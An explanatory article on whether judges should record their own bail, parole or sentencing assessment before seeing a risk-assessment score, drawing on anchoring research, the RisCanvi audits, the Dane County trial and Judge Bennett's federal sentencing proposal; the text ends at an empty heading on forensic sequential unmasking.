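# Using a predictive tool only after the judge's own assessment, as a double check

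## What the double-check procedure is and what it is meant to prevent

Many criminal courts give judges who decide on bail, sentence or parole a risk assessment tool, which is a checklist, formula or trained model that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, face a new arrest or miss court. The tool's output, called its score, can be a number, a risk category or a recommended decision. Judges usually see the score before forming a view of the case. In the double-check procedure, the judge sees the score only after recording her own assessment, and a rule set in advance determines what happens if the two differ. The aim is to keep the score from influencing her reading of the case while still letting her use it to catch something she missed.

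A hypothetical bail case shows the difference. Police have arrested a 24-year-old man for burglary. His four-page record includes two missed court dates. He has held a warehouse job since the spring, and his sister has come to court to offer him a room. A tool estimates a 40% chance that he will miss his next hearing and recommends cash bail.

When the score comes first, the judge sees the 40% on the file's top sheet and reads the rest with that figure in mind. The man's job and his sister count in his favor, so she lowers the estimate slightly, to perhaps 35%, and sets bail that he cannot pay. Afterwards nobody, including the judge, can tell how she would have assessed him without seeing the score first.

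In the judge-first sequence, the same judge reads the same four pages without the score, hears about the job and the sister, and writes down her provisional assessment: "20%, release with a reminder by text message". The clerk then hands her the score, which differs from her written estimate by twenty points, and she has to deal with the difference. She has reason to keep her 20% if the tool has no input for a sister with a spare room. But she may have skimmed past one of the two missed dates, which the tool counted, and that would be a reason to change her estimate. She then makes her final decision. The example doesn't show which sequence served the man or the public better, because that depends on whether he would have come to court.

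### What goes into a score and where it is used

The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use at the bail stage, is a fairly typical predictive tool. According to Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, it uses the defendant's age, history of misconduct and some other factors to give separate scores for the risk of a new conviction, a new violent conviction and failure to appear. A separate framework turns the scores into recommended release conditions, which get stricter as the scores rise, and the judge may disregard them. *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on such tools by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that the weights of the tool's nine factors appear to come from a logistic regression (a standard method of fitting weights to past cases), rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. Most tools now in use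 rely on older statistical methods like this one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one working example of advanced machine learning, a system at the Pennsylvania parole board.

Someone also has to choose the cut-off for "high risk." A model may give a man a 35% chance of rearrest, but whether that counts as high depends on which errors the court would rather make. Researchers therefore often judge a tool by the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six bail tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Scores of that quality are informative but often wrong, so a judge can make mistakes by ignoring them or by deferring to them.

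Risk scores are used at three main points in a case. At bail, they help assess whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until trial. At sentencing, Virginia has used a tool since 2003 to identify convicted people whom the court might divert from prison, and Wisconsin courts have used COMPAS, which Eric Loomis unsuccessfully challenged in *State v. Loomis*. At parole, and in decisions on leave from prison, scores help assess the risk of letting someone out early. The stage affects how a judge's decision compares with the score, because a sentence also reflects punishment and deterrence. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence may agree entirely with the tool about the risk. The double check can therefore expose a disagreement about risk only if the judge has written down an estimate of risk as well as an intended order.

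The judge and the tool use different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish recorded facts, which both can use, from facts that only the judge can observe, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo, and from noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's manner. The best argument for having the judge assess the case independently is that she can observe facts the tool lacks, but noise can also affect her assessment, which is the best argument for showing her the score at some point.

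### Anchoring and automation bias

The procedure is meant to prevent two errors, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring occurs when a number seen earlier influences a later estimate, even when the number is uninformative. People start from the number and typically adjust too little, as the judge did when she moved from 40% to 35%. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence of it in aviation, health care, the military and process control. In one study it cites, prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a decision aid wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable for the patient.

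A number from any source can cause anchoring. The judge's estimate could drift towards 40% even if the figure came from the prosecutor or a roll of dice. Automation bias comes from trust in a machine and can occur without a number, for example when a screen reads "cash bail recommended". If the judge writes down a provisional assessment before seeing the score, the score cannot anchor that assessment. Automation bias can still affect her afterwards. She may abandon a sound estimate of 20% because she assumes that the computer must know better.

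A third possibility is that the judge follows the score because it is good evidence. This makes the diagnosis harder, because her final figure will be close to the score in all three cases.

### RisCanvi: the system rates, an official confirms

RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool of the Catalan prison service, is an example of the score-first order in daily use and of how hard the diagnosis is. The Catalan government introduced it in 2009. Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, traces it to a commission set up in 2007 after public alarm over the release of a man convicted of several rapes. The tool predicts self-harm, violence inside the prison, reoffending in general, violent reoffending and breach of sentence, for instance by not returning from leave. Its short form has 10 factors and gives a rating of low or high, while the full form has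 43 factors and adds a medium rating.

*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool by Dribia Data Research that the Catalan justice department published, gives an example from the short form for violence in prison. A prisoner gets −3 points for serving a sentence rather than awaiting trial, +3 each for a history of violence, for bad conduct in prison and for drug or alcohol problems, and +2 for lack of money. The cut-off for high risk is 5. A sentenced man with a violent history and no money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2, which is low. A drug problem would raise his score to 5, the cut-off.

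AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators interview each prisoner about every six months and enter the factors into the program, which returns a level. About a hundred of the 750 staff who work with the tool are validators, who decide whether the level fits. Agudo and colleagues reduce the validator's choice to two buttons, validate and modify. The official never has to state a level before seeing the program's. The rating then informs proposals on leave, open conditions and parole, through which it reaches the judges who supervise the prisons. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that those judges defer to it almost entirely because they fear the consequences if they release someone with a high rating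 who then reoffends. He relies on legal and institutional documents and gives no count of judges' decisions.

Agudo and colleagues, drawing on reporting by Saura and Aragó, report that validators agreed with the level the tool gave in 96.8% of cases. A Catalan official gave AlgorithmWatch a similar figure ("in 95% of cases, if not more"). Eticas Foundation, however, says the multidisciplinary team usually modifies or refines the result. It may be describing the fuller report on the prisoner rather than the level itself, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

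Alongside the agreement rate, Agudo and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 18%, meaning that 18% of people rated risky went on to reoffend. This figure comes from official data from 2014, for which AlgorithmWatch reports a sensitivity of 77% (the share of reoffenders whom the tool had rated risky) and a specificity of 57% (the share of non-reoffenders whom it had rated low). Medium and high ratings both count as risky here. These percentages imply that about 110 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffended. The tool would have flagged 85 of them and missed 25, and it would also have flagged 383 of the 890 who did not reoffend. Of the 468 flagged prisoners, 85 (18%) therefore reoffended, while 507 (95%) of the 532 rated low did not. Most risky ratings were wrong mainly because reoffending was uncommon, which is also the main reason nearly all low ratings were right.

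Newer figures are somewhat different. Dribia Data Research tested the current formulas on people who left prison in 2015 and were followed until 2020, counting only a high rating as a positive. The last column below is calculated from the audit's error rates and the frequency of reoffending. The ranges allow for small inconsistencies in the audit's base rates.

| Full form | Share who reoffended | Reoffenders rated high | Non-reoffenders rated high | Implied predictive value |
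|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent reoffending | about 7% | 28% | 10% | 17–18% |
| Any reoffending | about 30% | 19% | 6% | 55–59% |

The 18% figure still roughly holds for violent reoffending, but for reoffending of any kind, a high rating was right more often than not. The tool's most noticeable weakness in the audit was that it did not give a high rating to 72% of violent reoffenders and 81% of all reoffenders. The sample was small, with about 2,250 full assessments, and the auditors applied the formulas retrospectively.

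The tool has changed little. The department moved the cut-offs in 2011 and later added the prediction of general reoffending, with weights from 2017. The auditors recommended a new machine-learning model or, if that was not possible, a review of the cut-offs. ARA's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the department expected to have a recalibrated version in use that year, and that government sources put the tool's success rate at 75 to 80%. Such a success rate is a poor guide when the outcome is rare, because a tool that never rated anyone high would be right about violent reoffending 93% of the time. Better data may come from a master's thesis, *Algorithmic determination of recidivism outcomes for improved risk prediction*, which links RisCanvi ratings to what happened after release for some 17,800 prisoners.

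Officials agree 97% of the time with a tool whose warnings are wrong four times out of five, but these two figures do not prove automation bias. Most ratings are low, and an official who confirms a low rating is usually right. Some agreement would also occur by chance. On the audit's figures, the full form rates about 11% of people high for violence, and two raters who each independently picked 11% at random would still agree on about 80% of prisoners. Prison staff also supply the factors, so the rating partly reflects their own judgement.

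Officials may also confirm a rating they doubt because changing it is burdensome. Martínez Cristóbal describes this in VioGén, the Spanish police tool for cases of gender violence, where officers must write an extra report to change a rating and do so in only about 5% of cases. That would be a serious problem, but it isn't automation bias, which is misplaced trust in a machine. Any test for automation bias also has to separate the cases in which the tool was wrong from those in which it was right, and the agreement rate does not.

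Evidence from American courts suggests that judges do not automatically defer to the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the first randomised field trial of such a tool with real judges, in which judges followed the Public Safety Assessment in 70% of cases. They see no sign of over-reliance in the field studies so far. By the same reasoning, though, 70% agreement cannot prove that the judges decided independently. In both settings, there is no record of what the official thought before the score appeared.

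### Record, reveal, resolve

In the double check, the judge first records a provisional assessment in the file, in a form that can be compared with the score. The judge then sees the score, and any difference is resolved under a disagreement rule, which might require written reasons, a second opinion or only another look at the file. Brookings recommends a detailed explanation whenever a judge deviates from the tool's recommendation. In a court where judges see the score first, this rule requires an explanation only from judges who disagree with the tool. With a provisional assessment on file, the court could also ask a judge to explain why she gave up her own view.

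Whether all this helps is really two questions, and the evidence answers them differently. One is whether the provisional assessment is better than the judgement the same person would have formed with the score already in view. There is some reason to think so when the score is wrong: Agudo and colleagues, who simulated RisCanvi in the laboratory, found lower accuracy when participants saw a wrong assessment before judging. The other is whether the final decision is better, and that depends on what people do once the score appears. Some changes are helpful switches, from a wrong provisional assessment to a right final decision. Others are harmful switches, from right to wrong. The relation is simple:

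right final decisions = right provisional assessments + helpful switches − harmful switches

Suppose judges decide 69 of 100 cases correctly when they see the tool's score first. When they make their own assessment first, they get 72 right provisionally, but after seeing the score they correct 5 wrong decisions and change 8 right ones to wrong, which leaves them with 69. The people before the court gain nothing from the better first judgement, because the final decisions are no more accurate.

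That equation is difficult to fill in for a real court, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. In a laboratory, the researcher can choose cases with a known answer and count every switch, but the participants usually aren't judges and their decisions don't send anyone to jail.

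## How a score seen first changes a judge's decision

A risk score on the top sheet of a bail file can anchor the judge's own estimate of the risk. It can also make her read the rest of the file less closely, because the question already seems answered. And it can make her wary of going against it, since people will more readily blame a judge who released a man against a tool's recommendation than one who followed it. If she makes a provisional assessment before seeing the score, the score can't anchor that assessment or cut short her reading. She may still fear blame, because she knows the score by the time she signs the order.

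### Anchoring

Psychologists explain anchoring in two main ways. One is insufficient adjustment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974. A person starts at the number she has seen, moves away from it and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose the judge in the burglary case would find any risk between 15% and 35% plausible. Starting from a score of 40%, she stops at about 35%, whereas from 5% she would have stopped at about 15%. Adjustment takes effort, and *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that attributes short adjustments partly to time pressure and mental load.

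The other explanation is selective retrieval. When the judge asks herself whether the man really could be a 40% risk, she readily recalls the facts that fit, the burglary and the two missed dates. His job and his sister come to mind less easily, so they count for less when she settles on a figure. Extra time should help a judge who stopped adjusting too soon, but a judge who already remembers the file selectively may spend that time going over the same damaging facts.

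Researchers measure the strength of the pull with the anchoring index. They give two groups the same case with different numbers attached and compare the answers:

anchoring index = difference between the groups' mean answers ÷ difference between the two numbers

Suppose one group of judges hears a prosecutor request 12 months for a robbery, and another group hears a request for 36 months for the same robbery. The first group gives an average sentence of 18 months, and the second gives 27. The index is the difference between the average sentences divided by the difference between the requests, (27 − 18) ÷ (36 − 12), or 0.375. Each extra year requested therefore added an average of four and a half months to the sentence. An index of 0 would mean that the request had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean that the average sentence rose by as much as the request.

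A prosecutor may have good reasons for asking for 36 months, so some of that movement could be sensible. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, ruled out this explanation by using a number that obviously meant nothing. They asked legal professionals to read a shoplifting case and set the prosecutor's demand themselves by throwing a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. People who threw a 3 gave sentences averaging about 5.3 months, and people who threw a 9 averaged about 7.8, an index of roughly 0.4. Their expertise did not prevent the effect. The researchers also found that incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high number, as selective retrieval would predict. A later meta-analysis of such experiments by Bystranowski and colleagues found that anchors affect numerical decisions in law more generally.

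A risk score differs from a pair of dice because it contains information, and a sensible judge should move towards it to some extent. Rastogi and colleagues offer a way to say how far is too far. In their model, a person multiplies three ratios to reach the odds of an outcome:

odds = (evidence in the file)^α × (machine's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

If all three exponents equal 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. Anchoring means that β is greater than 1, so the score counts for more than it should. A judge might start with even odds that the man will miss court. The facts in his file are three times as common among people who appear, which gives a ratio of 1/3. His score is twice as common among people who don't, which gives a ratio of 2. Multiplying these gives odds of 2/3, or a 40% chance that he misses court. With β = 2, the score's ratio is squared to 4,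 which raises the odds to 4/3 and the chance to 57%, so the judge now expects him to miss court on the same evidence.

The formula treats the file and the score as separate evidence, but they often overlap. The Public Safety Assessment draws on the same criminal record that the judge reads. If she marks the man down for his missed court dates and then again for a score that reflects them, she has counted them twice. She can make this mistake whether she sees the score first or uses it later to revise a provisional assessment.

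### Checking less because the machine has answered

A judge who trusts the tool may never learn the relevant facts, whereas an anchored judge reads them but gives them the wrong weight. For example, a trusting judge might see "cash bail recommended", skim the file and not ask whether the defendant has somewhere to live. This is a form of automation bias, and expertise does not reliably prevent it, since wrong suggestions have misled experienced radiologists too.

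Rastogi and colleagues tested whether having more time makes people less likely to follow a wrong AI prediction. They asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass or fail a course. Participants first practised on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 new students with the AI's prediction in view, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so an attentive person had good reason to disagree with it. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions, whatever the time limit. Extra time weakened the AI's influence, but people given 25 seconds still agreed with about a third of the reversed predictions.

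A second experiment with 479 people was less encouraging. This time the participants knew three facts about each student that the AI did not, much as a judge may know about the sister. One group worked without the AI. The others saw its prediction and differed in how much time they had. The most telling results come from cases in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low:

| Group | Time per case of this kind | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
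|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI prediction, same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with a note that the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

People who saw the wrong prediction did far worse than people who had the same 25 seconds and saw nothing. Extra time alone recovered about one point of the loss, while extra time with a warning recovered about seven. The study does not show how much of the loss came from anchoring and how much from reduced checking, because both appear in the data as agreement with the machine. Either way, the result supports hiding the prediction until a person has formed a first view, rather than showing it and telling her to take her time.

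Overall, people did about equally well with and without the AI. Those without it were right in 61.9% of all cases, and the groups with it were right in 61.0% to 61.9%, because following correct predictions helped them about as much as following wrong ones hurt them. The participants were lay people judging students for a small bonus, and the researchers had deliberately overstated the AI's accuracy to induce anchoring. A judge who has watched a tool fail for years may trust it less than these participants did.

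### Blame for overruling the tool

A judge can believe that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this. Suppose the judge considers it three times as bad to release someone who then misses court as to detain someone who would have come. She should release anyone whose risk is 25% or lower, because at 25% the expected costs of the two mistakes are equal. The model then adds a personal cost, Δ, for releasing someone against the tool's recommendation and being wrong:

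highest risk at which she releases = cost of wrongly detaining ÷ (cost of wrongly detaining + cost of wrongly releasing + Δ)

With costs of 1 and 3 and no recommendation, this gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. If the tool recommends detention and Δ is 2, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. If she puts a man's risk at 20% in both cases, after taking the tool's information into account, she releases him in the first and detains him in the second.

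A judge may fear an audit or critical press coverage if she departs from the tool's recommendation and is wrong. She may also be especially averse to a loss she could have avoided by following the tool. In either case she follows it too often and fails to use what she alone knows about the defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending detention less often, or giving no recommendation in borderline cases. The court would lose some information, but the judge would be free to use her own.

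Testing whether recommendations work like this in practice requires a court that introduced them without giving judges new information. Kentucky came close to doing this in June 2011, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the state's records of about 131,000 cases. Court officers there already scored defendants with a checklist and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. A new law made them report the level every time, using the same checklist. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which covered 90% of cases. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

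Recommendations seem to change decisions even when judges already know the risk level. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had not been asking for the risk level before the law required it, though Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points (30 to 40%) from a base of 16% for defendants just under the high-risk line. The rate also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, for people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low risk without a checklist.

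Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could attribute the decision to the legislature. Her results fit that account, but she did not measure blame, and some judges may have wanted to do what the law recommended. Saving effort is a less convincing explanation, because overriding the recommendation took little work. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), which studied the same law, found that release rates soon began to fall again and by 2015 were lower than before the law. If the recommendation did protect judges from blame, either that protection weakened or the judges' old habits had a stronger effect.

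Having the judge assess the case first does not remove this pressure. The judge in the burglary case can write "20%, release", see that the recommendation is cash bail, still believe her 20%, and set bail because she would rather not have to explain a release that went wrong. The file would at least show that she had changed her decision and not her estimate. But if she first wrote "detain", then released the man on the tool's advice and he committed a crime, a journalist could quote her doubts against her. A court that wants to reduce the pressure has to change the recommendation or the consequences of overruling it. Removing the words "cash bail" but leaving the 40% may not be enough since, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out, people can read a recommendation into a high score.

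### How much scores change decisions in real courts

The best evidence on real decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person, but the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family. The judge then chose between a signature bond (a written promise to return) and cash bail.

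The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analysis covers the first 12 months and includes 1,891 people, whom the researchers followed for a year.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bail, smaller amounts | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bail, larger amounts | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
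| Missed a court date | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent crime | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

Showing the judge the score barely changed the overall mix of decisions or what people did afterwards. Imai and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated risky. Only 400 of the 1,891 people were women.

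Seeing the score can change individual decisions even when the total number of people given cash bail stays the same. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, including recommendations the judge never saw. Judge and tool agreed in 69.9% of cases when the score was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible, a difference of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0) that is unlikely to be chance. Showing the score raised the share of people who got cash bail from 43% to 52% where the tool recommended cash bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% where the tool recommended a signature bond. The two shifts cancelled out because the tool recommended signature bonds more often.

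In Dane County, judges usually reached the same answer as the tool without seeing its recommendation, and seeing it raised agreement by a few percentage points.

To test whether the extra agreement improved the decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond for someone who did not. The selective label problem prevents anyone from counting needless cash bail directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare its rate in the two groups without knowing either rate. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so if fewer of these people got one in one group, more of them must have got cash bail.

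When the score was hidden, 487 people on signature bonds appeared in court and 218 missed a court date. When it was shown, 484 appeared and 221 did not. On those counts, the error rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher with the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. But a rough calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

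They also estimate what would have happened if the court had followed the tool every time. It would have made significantly more errors about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it. A judge in this court who deferred more to the tool would therefore have made worse decisions. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial's data to search for better scoring and recommendation rules. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) replaces the real decisions in the data with those of simulated judges to see how the judges' biases alter the estimated effect of a tool.

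The Dane County trial compared showing judges the score with not showing it, so it did not test having judges make their own assessment first, but it does suggest how much that order could have helped. Showing the score moved a net one decision in 18 towards the tool, and some of those moves may have been for the better. Preventing only the harmful moves would have made a small improvement, unless many judges also moved away from the tool and the net figure hides a larger effect. Only a trial that randomised the order could show what difference it makes.

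The average effects also look limited elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. Richard Berk found that Pennsylvania's parole board released roughly the same proportion of prisoners with or without a machine-learning forecast. In Chicago, a journalist who reviewed more than 1,500 bail cases found that judges went against a new tool 85% of the time.

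Averages can also hide large differences between judges, as in Virginia, where the state's diversion tool covers drug and property offenders. In the 2016 fiscal year, 3,396 people scored low enough for an alternative sentence, such as probation or treatment. Judges gave an alternative to 42% of them, and to 23% of the people who scored too high. Individual judges gave alternatives to anywhere from 7% to 85% of low scorers.

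Judges' attitudes to the tool explain some of this. In a survey that 85 of the state's 161 Circuit Court judges answered, about half said that they always or almost always considered the score. One wrote that they paid very little attention to the worksheets, and compared using them to going to psychics. But seven in ten said that their area had too few alternatives to prison, and judges used alternatives more where treatment was easier to find. A judge who sends a low-scoring man to prison may have ignored the score, or may have accepted it but found that the nearest clinic had a 13-week waiting list.

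## Recording the judge's own assessment before the score is shown

If a Virginia judge imprisoned an offender with a low risk score, a provisional assessment in the file could show whether she disagreed with the score, but only if she had recorded her own estimate of the offender's risk.

### What the judge writes down

The quickest thing for a judge to record is a decision, such as "release". A court can later count how often judges changed their decisions after seeing the score, but it will miss any influence that didn't change a decision. Suppose the judge in the burglary case writes "release", sees the tool's 40% and privately raises her own estimate from 20% to 30%. She still releases the man, so the file shows no effect.

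If a judge writes "20%" before seeing a score of 40% and "30%" afterwards, the file shows that she moved halfway to the score. Over many cases, the court can also check her estimates against what happened. If they are accurate, about one in five of the people she put at 20% and released will miss court, though this check can't cover the people she detained. Her estimate and the score must refer to the same event over the same period. If the tool predicts whether a defendant will miss any hearing before trial and the judge is thinking only of the next one, a gap between the two figures may not be a disagreement.

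At sentencing, a judge can record her assessment as a range in months. She can usefully compare it with another range, but not with a 40% chance of rearrest, because a sentence reflects more than risk.

The judge's reasons take the longest to write, and she will need them most when she sees the score. Suppose the score is high because the defendant missed two court dates. If the judge wrote "two missed dates, but a job and a place to stay", she has already counted them and should be slow to change her assessment. If her note mentions only one missed date, she can see from the score that she overlooked the other. If she recorded only a number, the court would see that she changed her assessment but not whether she had good reason to.

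### Judge Bennett's proposal for federal sentencing

The most detailed plan for recording the judge's own assessment first comes from American federal sentencing, where the number judges see early is a range of months. The range comes from a table in the federal Sentencing Guidelines that combines 43 levels of offence seriousness with six categories of criminal history. Nearly all of the table's 258 cells give a range. These ranges bound judges from 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a), judges must now weigh the range alongside other matters, including the circumstances of the offence, the defendant's history and the purposes of punishment. The sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for those purposes.

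Before the hearing, a probation officer sends the judge a presentence report. Mark Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa, had read more than 3,500 of these and found that the calculation of the Guidelines sentencing range always came before most of the other material, often preceded only by the description of the offence. In *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing* (2014), he argued that the range therefore anchors judges before they have read much about the person.

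Bennett's main evidence from real sentences is that they changed little once the ranges stopped being binding. The average federal sentence was 49 months between 1996 and early 2003, when the ranges were binding, and 49 months again between late 2007 and 2011, when they were not. Below-range sentences that prosecutors had not sponsored rose only from 15.4% to 17.4% of the total. Ryan Scott, a legal scholar, attributes some of this to judges who agree with the Guidelines or follow them for institutional reasons. Bennett accepts that there are such judges but thinks too many others dislike the Guidelines for this to explain the whole pattern. The averages aren't enough to settle the disagreement, partly because they also depend on which crimes prosecutors bring to court. It would help if judges wrote down their own estimate before seeing the range. A judge who agrees with the Guidelines should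 often write something close to the range, whereas a judge anchored by the range would write something else and then move toward it.

Bennett's procedure has five steps, and the judge completes the first four before the hearing:

1. The probation officer puts the offence, the defendant's personal history and the other non-numerical matters at the front of the report.
2. The judge reads that part and writes down a tentative sentencing range.
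3. She turns to figures that the reports did not then include, such as average sentences for the offence in her district and nationally, and reoffending rates for people with similar records. Bennett hoped that these would counteract the pull of the Guidelines.
4. She reads the Guidelines range, asks why her own differs from it, and adjusts hers by as much as she thinks the Guidelines deserve.
5. At the hearing she resolves any dispute about the Guidelines calculation, listens to the witnesses, the lawyers and the defendant, and pronounces the sentence.

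*Mass Incarceration at Sentencing* (Traum, 2013) describes the case of Myles Haynes, which illustrates what might change if judges recorded their own assessment first. Haynes took part in two sales of crack cocaine, three to four grams in all, to an undercover agent at a Boston housing project. He was a father of two who had trained as an emergency medical technician, and he had completed five years' probation after an earlier violent felony. His Guidelines range was 33 to 41 months, based on the amount of the drug, his record, the location and his guilty plea, and on almost nothing else about him. A judge who sees that range first may treat his children and his training as reasons to take off a few months. If she read about them first, she might write "6 to 12 months" and then have to explain a gap of at least 21 months. She might narrow the gap if she decided she had given the violent felony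 too little weight.

Bennett thinks judges need the written figure because they are poor at noticing their own biases. In one study he cites, 35 of 36 judges placed themselves in the top half of the group at avoiding racial prejudice. To correct for a bias, a judge has to know its direction and size, and she can't learn either from a single final sentence. If she records a tentative sentence before considering the Guidelines and another afterward, she at least has a difference to examine, although part of it may be a sensible response to the Guidelines. The proposal is based on anchoring studies and sentencing statistics, and Bennett offers no trial of the reordered report.

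Not all of this transfers to risk scores. A Guidelines range is in the same unit as the sentence, so a judge can adopt it as it stands, whereas a 40% risk leads to detention only if she thinks 40% is too high. She may also reject a range as too harsh, which is a disagreement about policy. If she disagrees with a score, she disagrees about what a person will do, and if she releases him, she can find out what he does. But she can still record her own assessment before seeing a score, and Bennett applied this routine to predictive information too. In his procedure, the judge would not see the reoffending rates until she had written her first range.

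### The rule that courts start with the Guidelines

The legal objection to Bennett's plan comes from *Gall v. United States* (2007), a U.S. Supreme Court case that widened judges' discretion. Gall had spent seven months in an ecstasy-dealing conspiracy, left it, finished college and started a business. His Guidelines range was 30 to 37 months in prison, and the judge gave him 36 months' probation. An appeals court overturned the sentence. The Supreme Court sided with the sentencing judge, but it also said that courts should begin every sentencing by calculating the range correctly, as "the starting point and the initial benchmark". Failing to calculate the range is a significant procedural error. In *United States v. Davis* (2016), a federal appeals court wrote that failing to start with the Guidelines is in itself a ground for resentencing.

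Bennett argues that *Gall* does not stop a judge from writing down "6 to 12 months" before looking at the guidelines range, because the case governs the hearing, not the judge's preparation for it. He says that neither *Gall* nor the federal rule on presentence reports dictates the order of the report's contents or what the judge reads first. He is confident that most judges already settle on a tentative sentence before the hearing, so his plan would change only what they have read when they do so.

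A footnote in *Gall* makes this answer less certain. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote there that district courts must "begin their analysis with the Guidelines" and keep them in mind throughout, and a judge's analysis surely includes some of what she does at her desk. In practice, an appeals court reviews the calculation, the hearing and the explanation, and a judge who gets those right probably won't be reversed. But if her tentative range goes into the file, a prosecutor who thought the sentence too low could quote it on appeal as proof that she hadn't begun with the Guidelines. She could keep her note private, but then nobody else could use it to check whether the Guidelines had influenced her.

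Traum would rather change the rule so that judges consider the Guidelines "midstream". They would start with the offence and the person, then turn to the purposes of punishment and the available alternatives, and then propose a sentence. They would check that proposal against the Guidelines, and might then adjust it or justify it better. Traum wants courts to consider the harm that prison does to families and neighbourhoods. She believes that the statute permits her order but accepts that the Supreme Court's decisions currently do not. Bennett thinks she concedes too much, because he reads *Gall* more narrowly. The two plans involve much the same steps, but Traum's would make them part of the court's official reasoning and needs a change in doctrine, while a judge could adopt Bennett's on her own.

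The official order has since stayed the same. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, sets out two steps and cites *Gall* for them. The court first determines the range, and only then considers the other statutory factors, such as the defendant's history and characteristics. The Commission removed a middle step, in which courts considered the manual's listed reasons for leaving the range. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025), courts had come to rely more on the statute instead. A further amendment, summarised in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendment Simplification* (2026), shortens the calculation by deleting 26 rarely used offence characteristics out of 298. Bennett can still argue that the two steps describe what the court does and not the order in which a judge reads her papers,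 but a cautious judge might not want to test that argument on appeal.

*Gall*'s starting-point rule applies to the Guidelines, so it does not prevent a court from hiding a risk score until the judge has recorded her own assessment. A state judge who writes down her own risk estimate, say 20%, before seeing a bail score breaks no starting-point rule unless her state requires judges to start with the score.

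### Sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories

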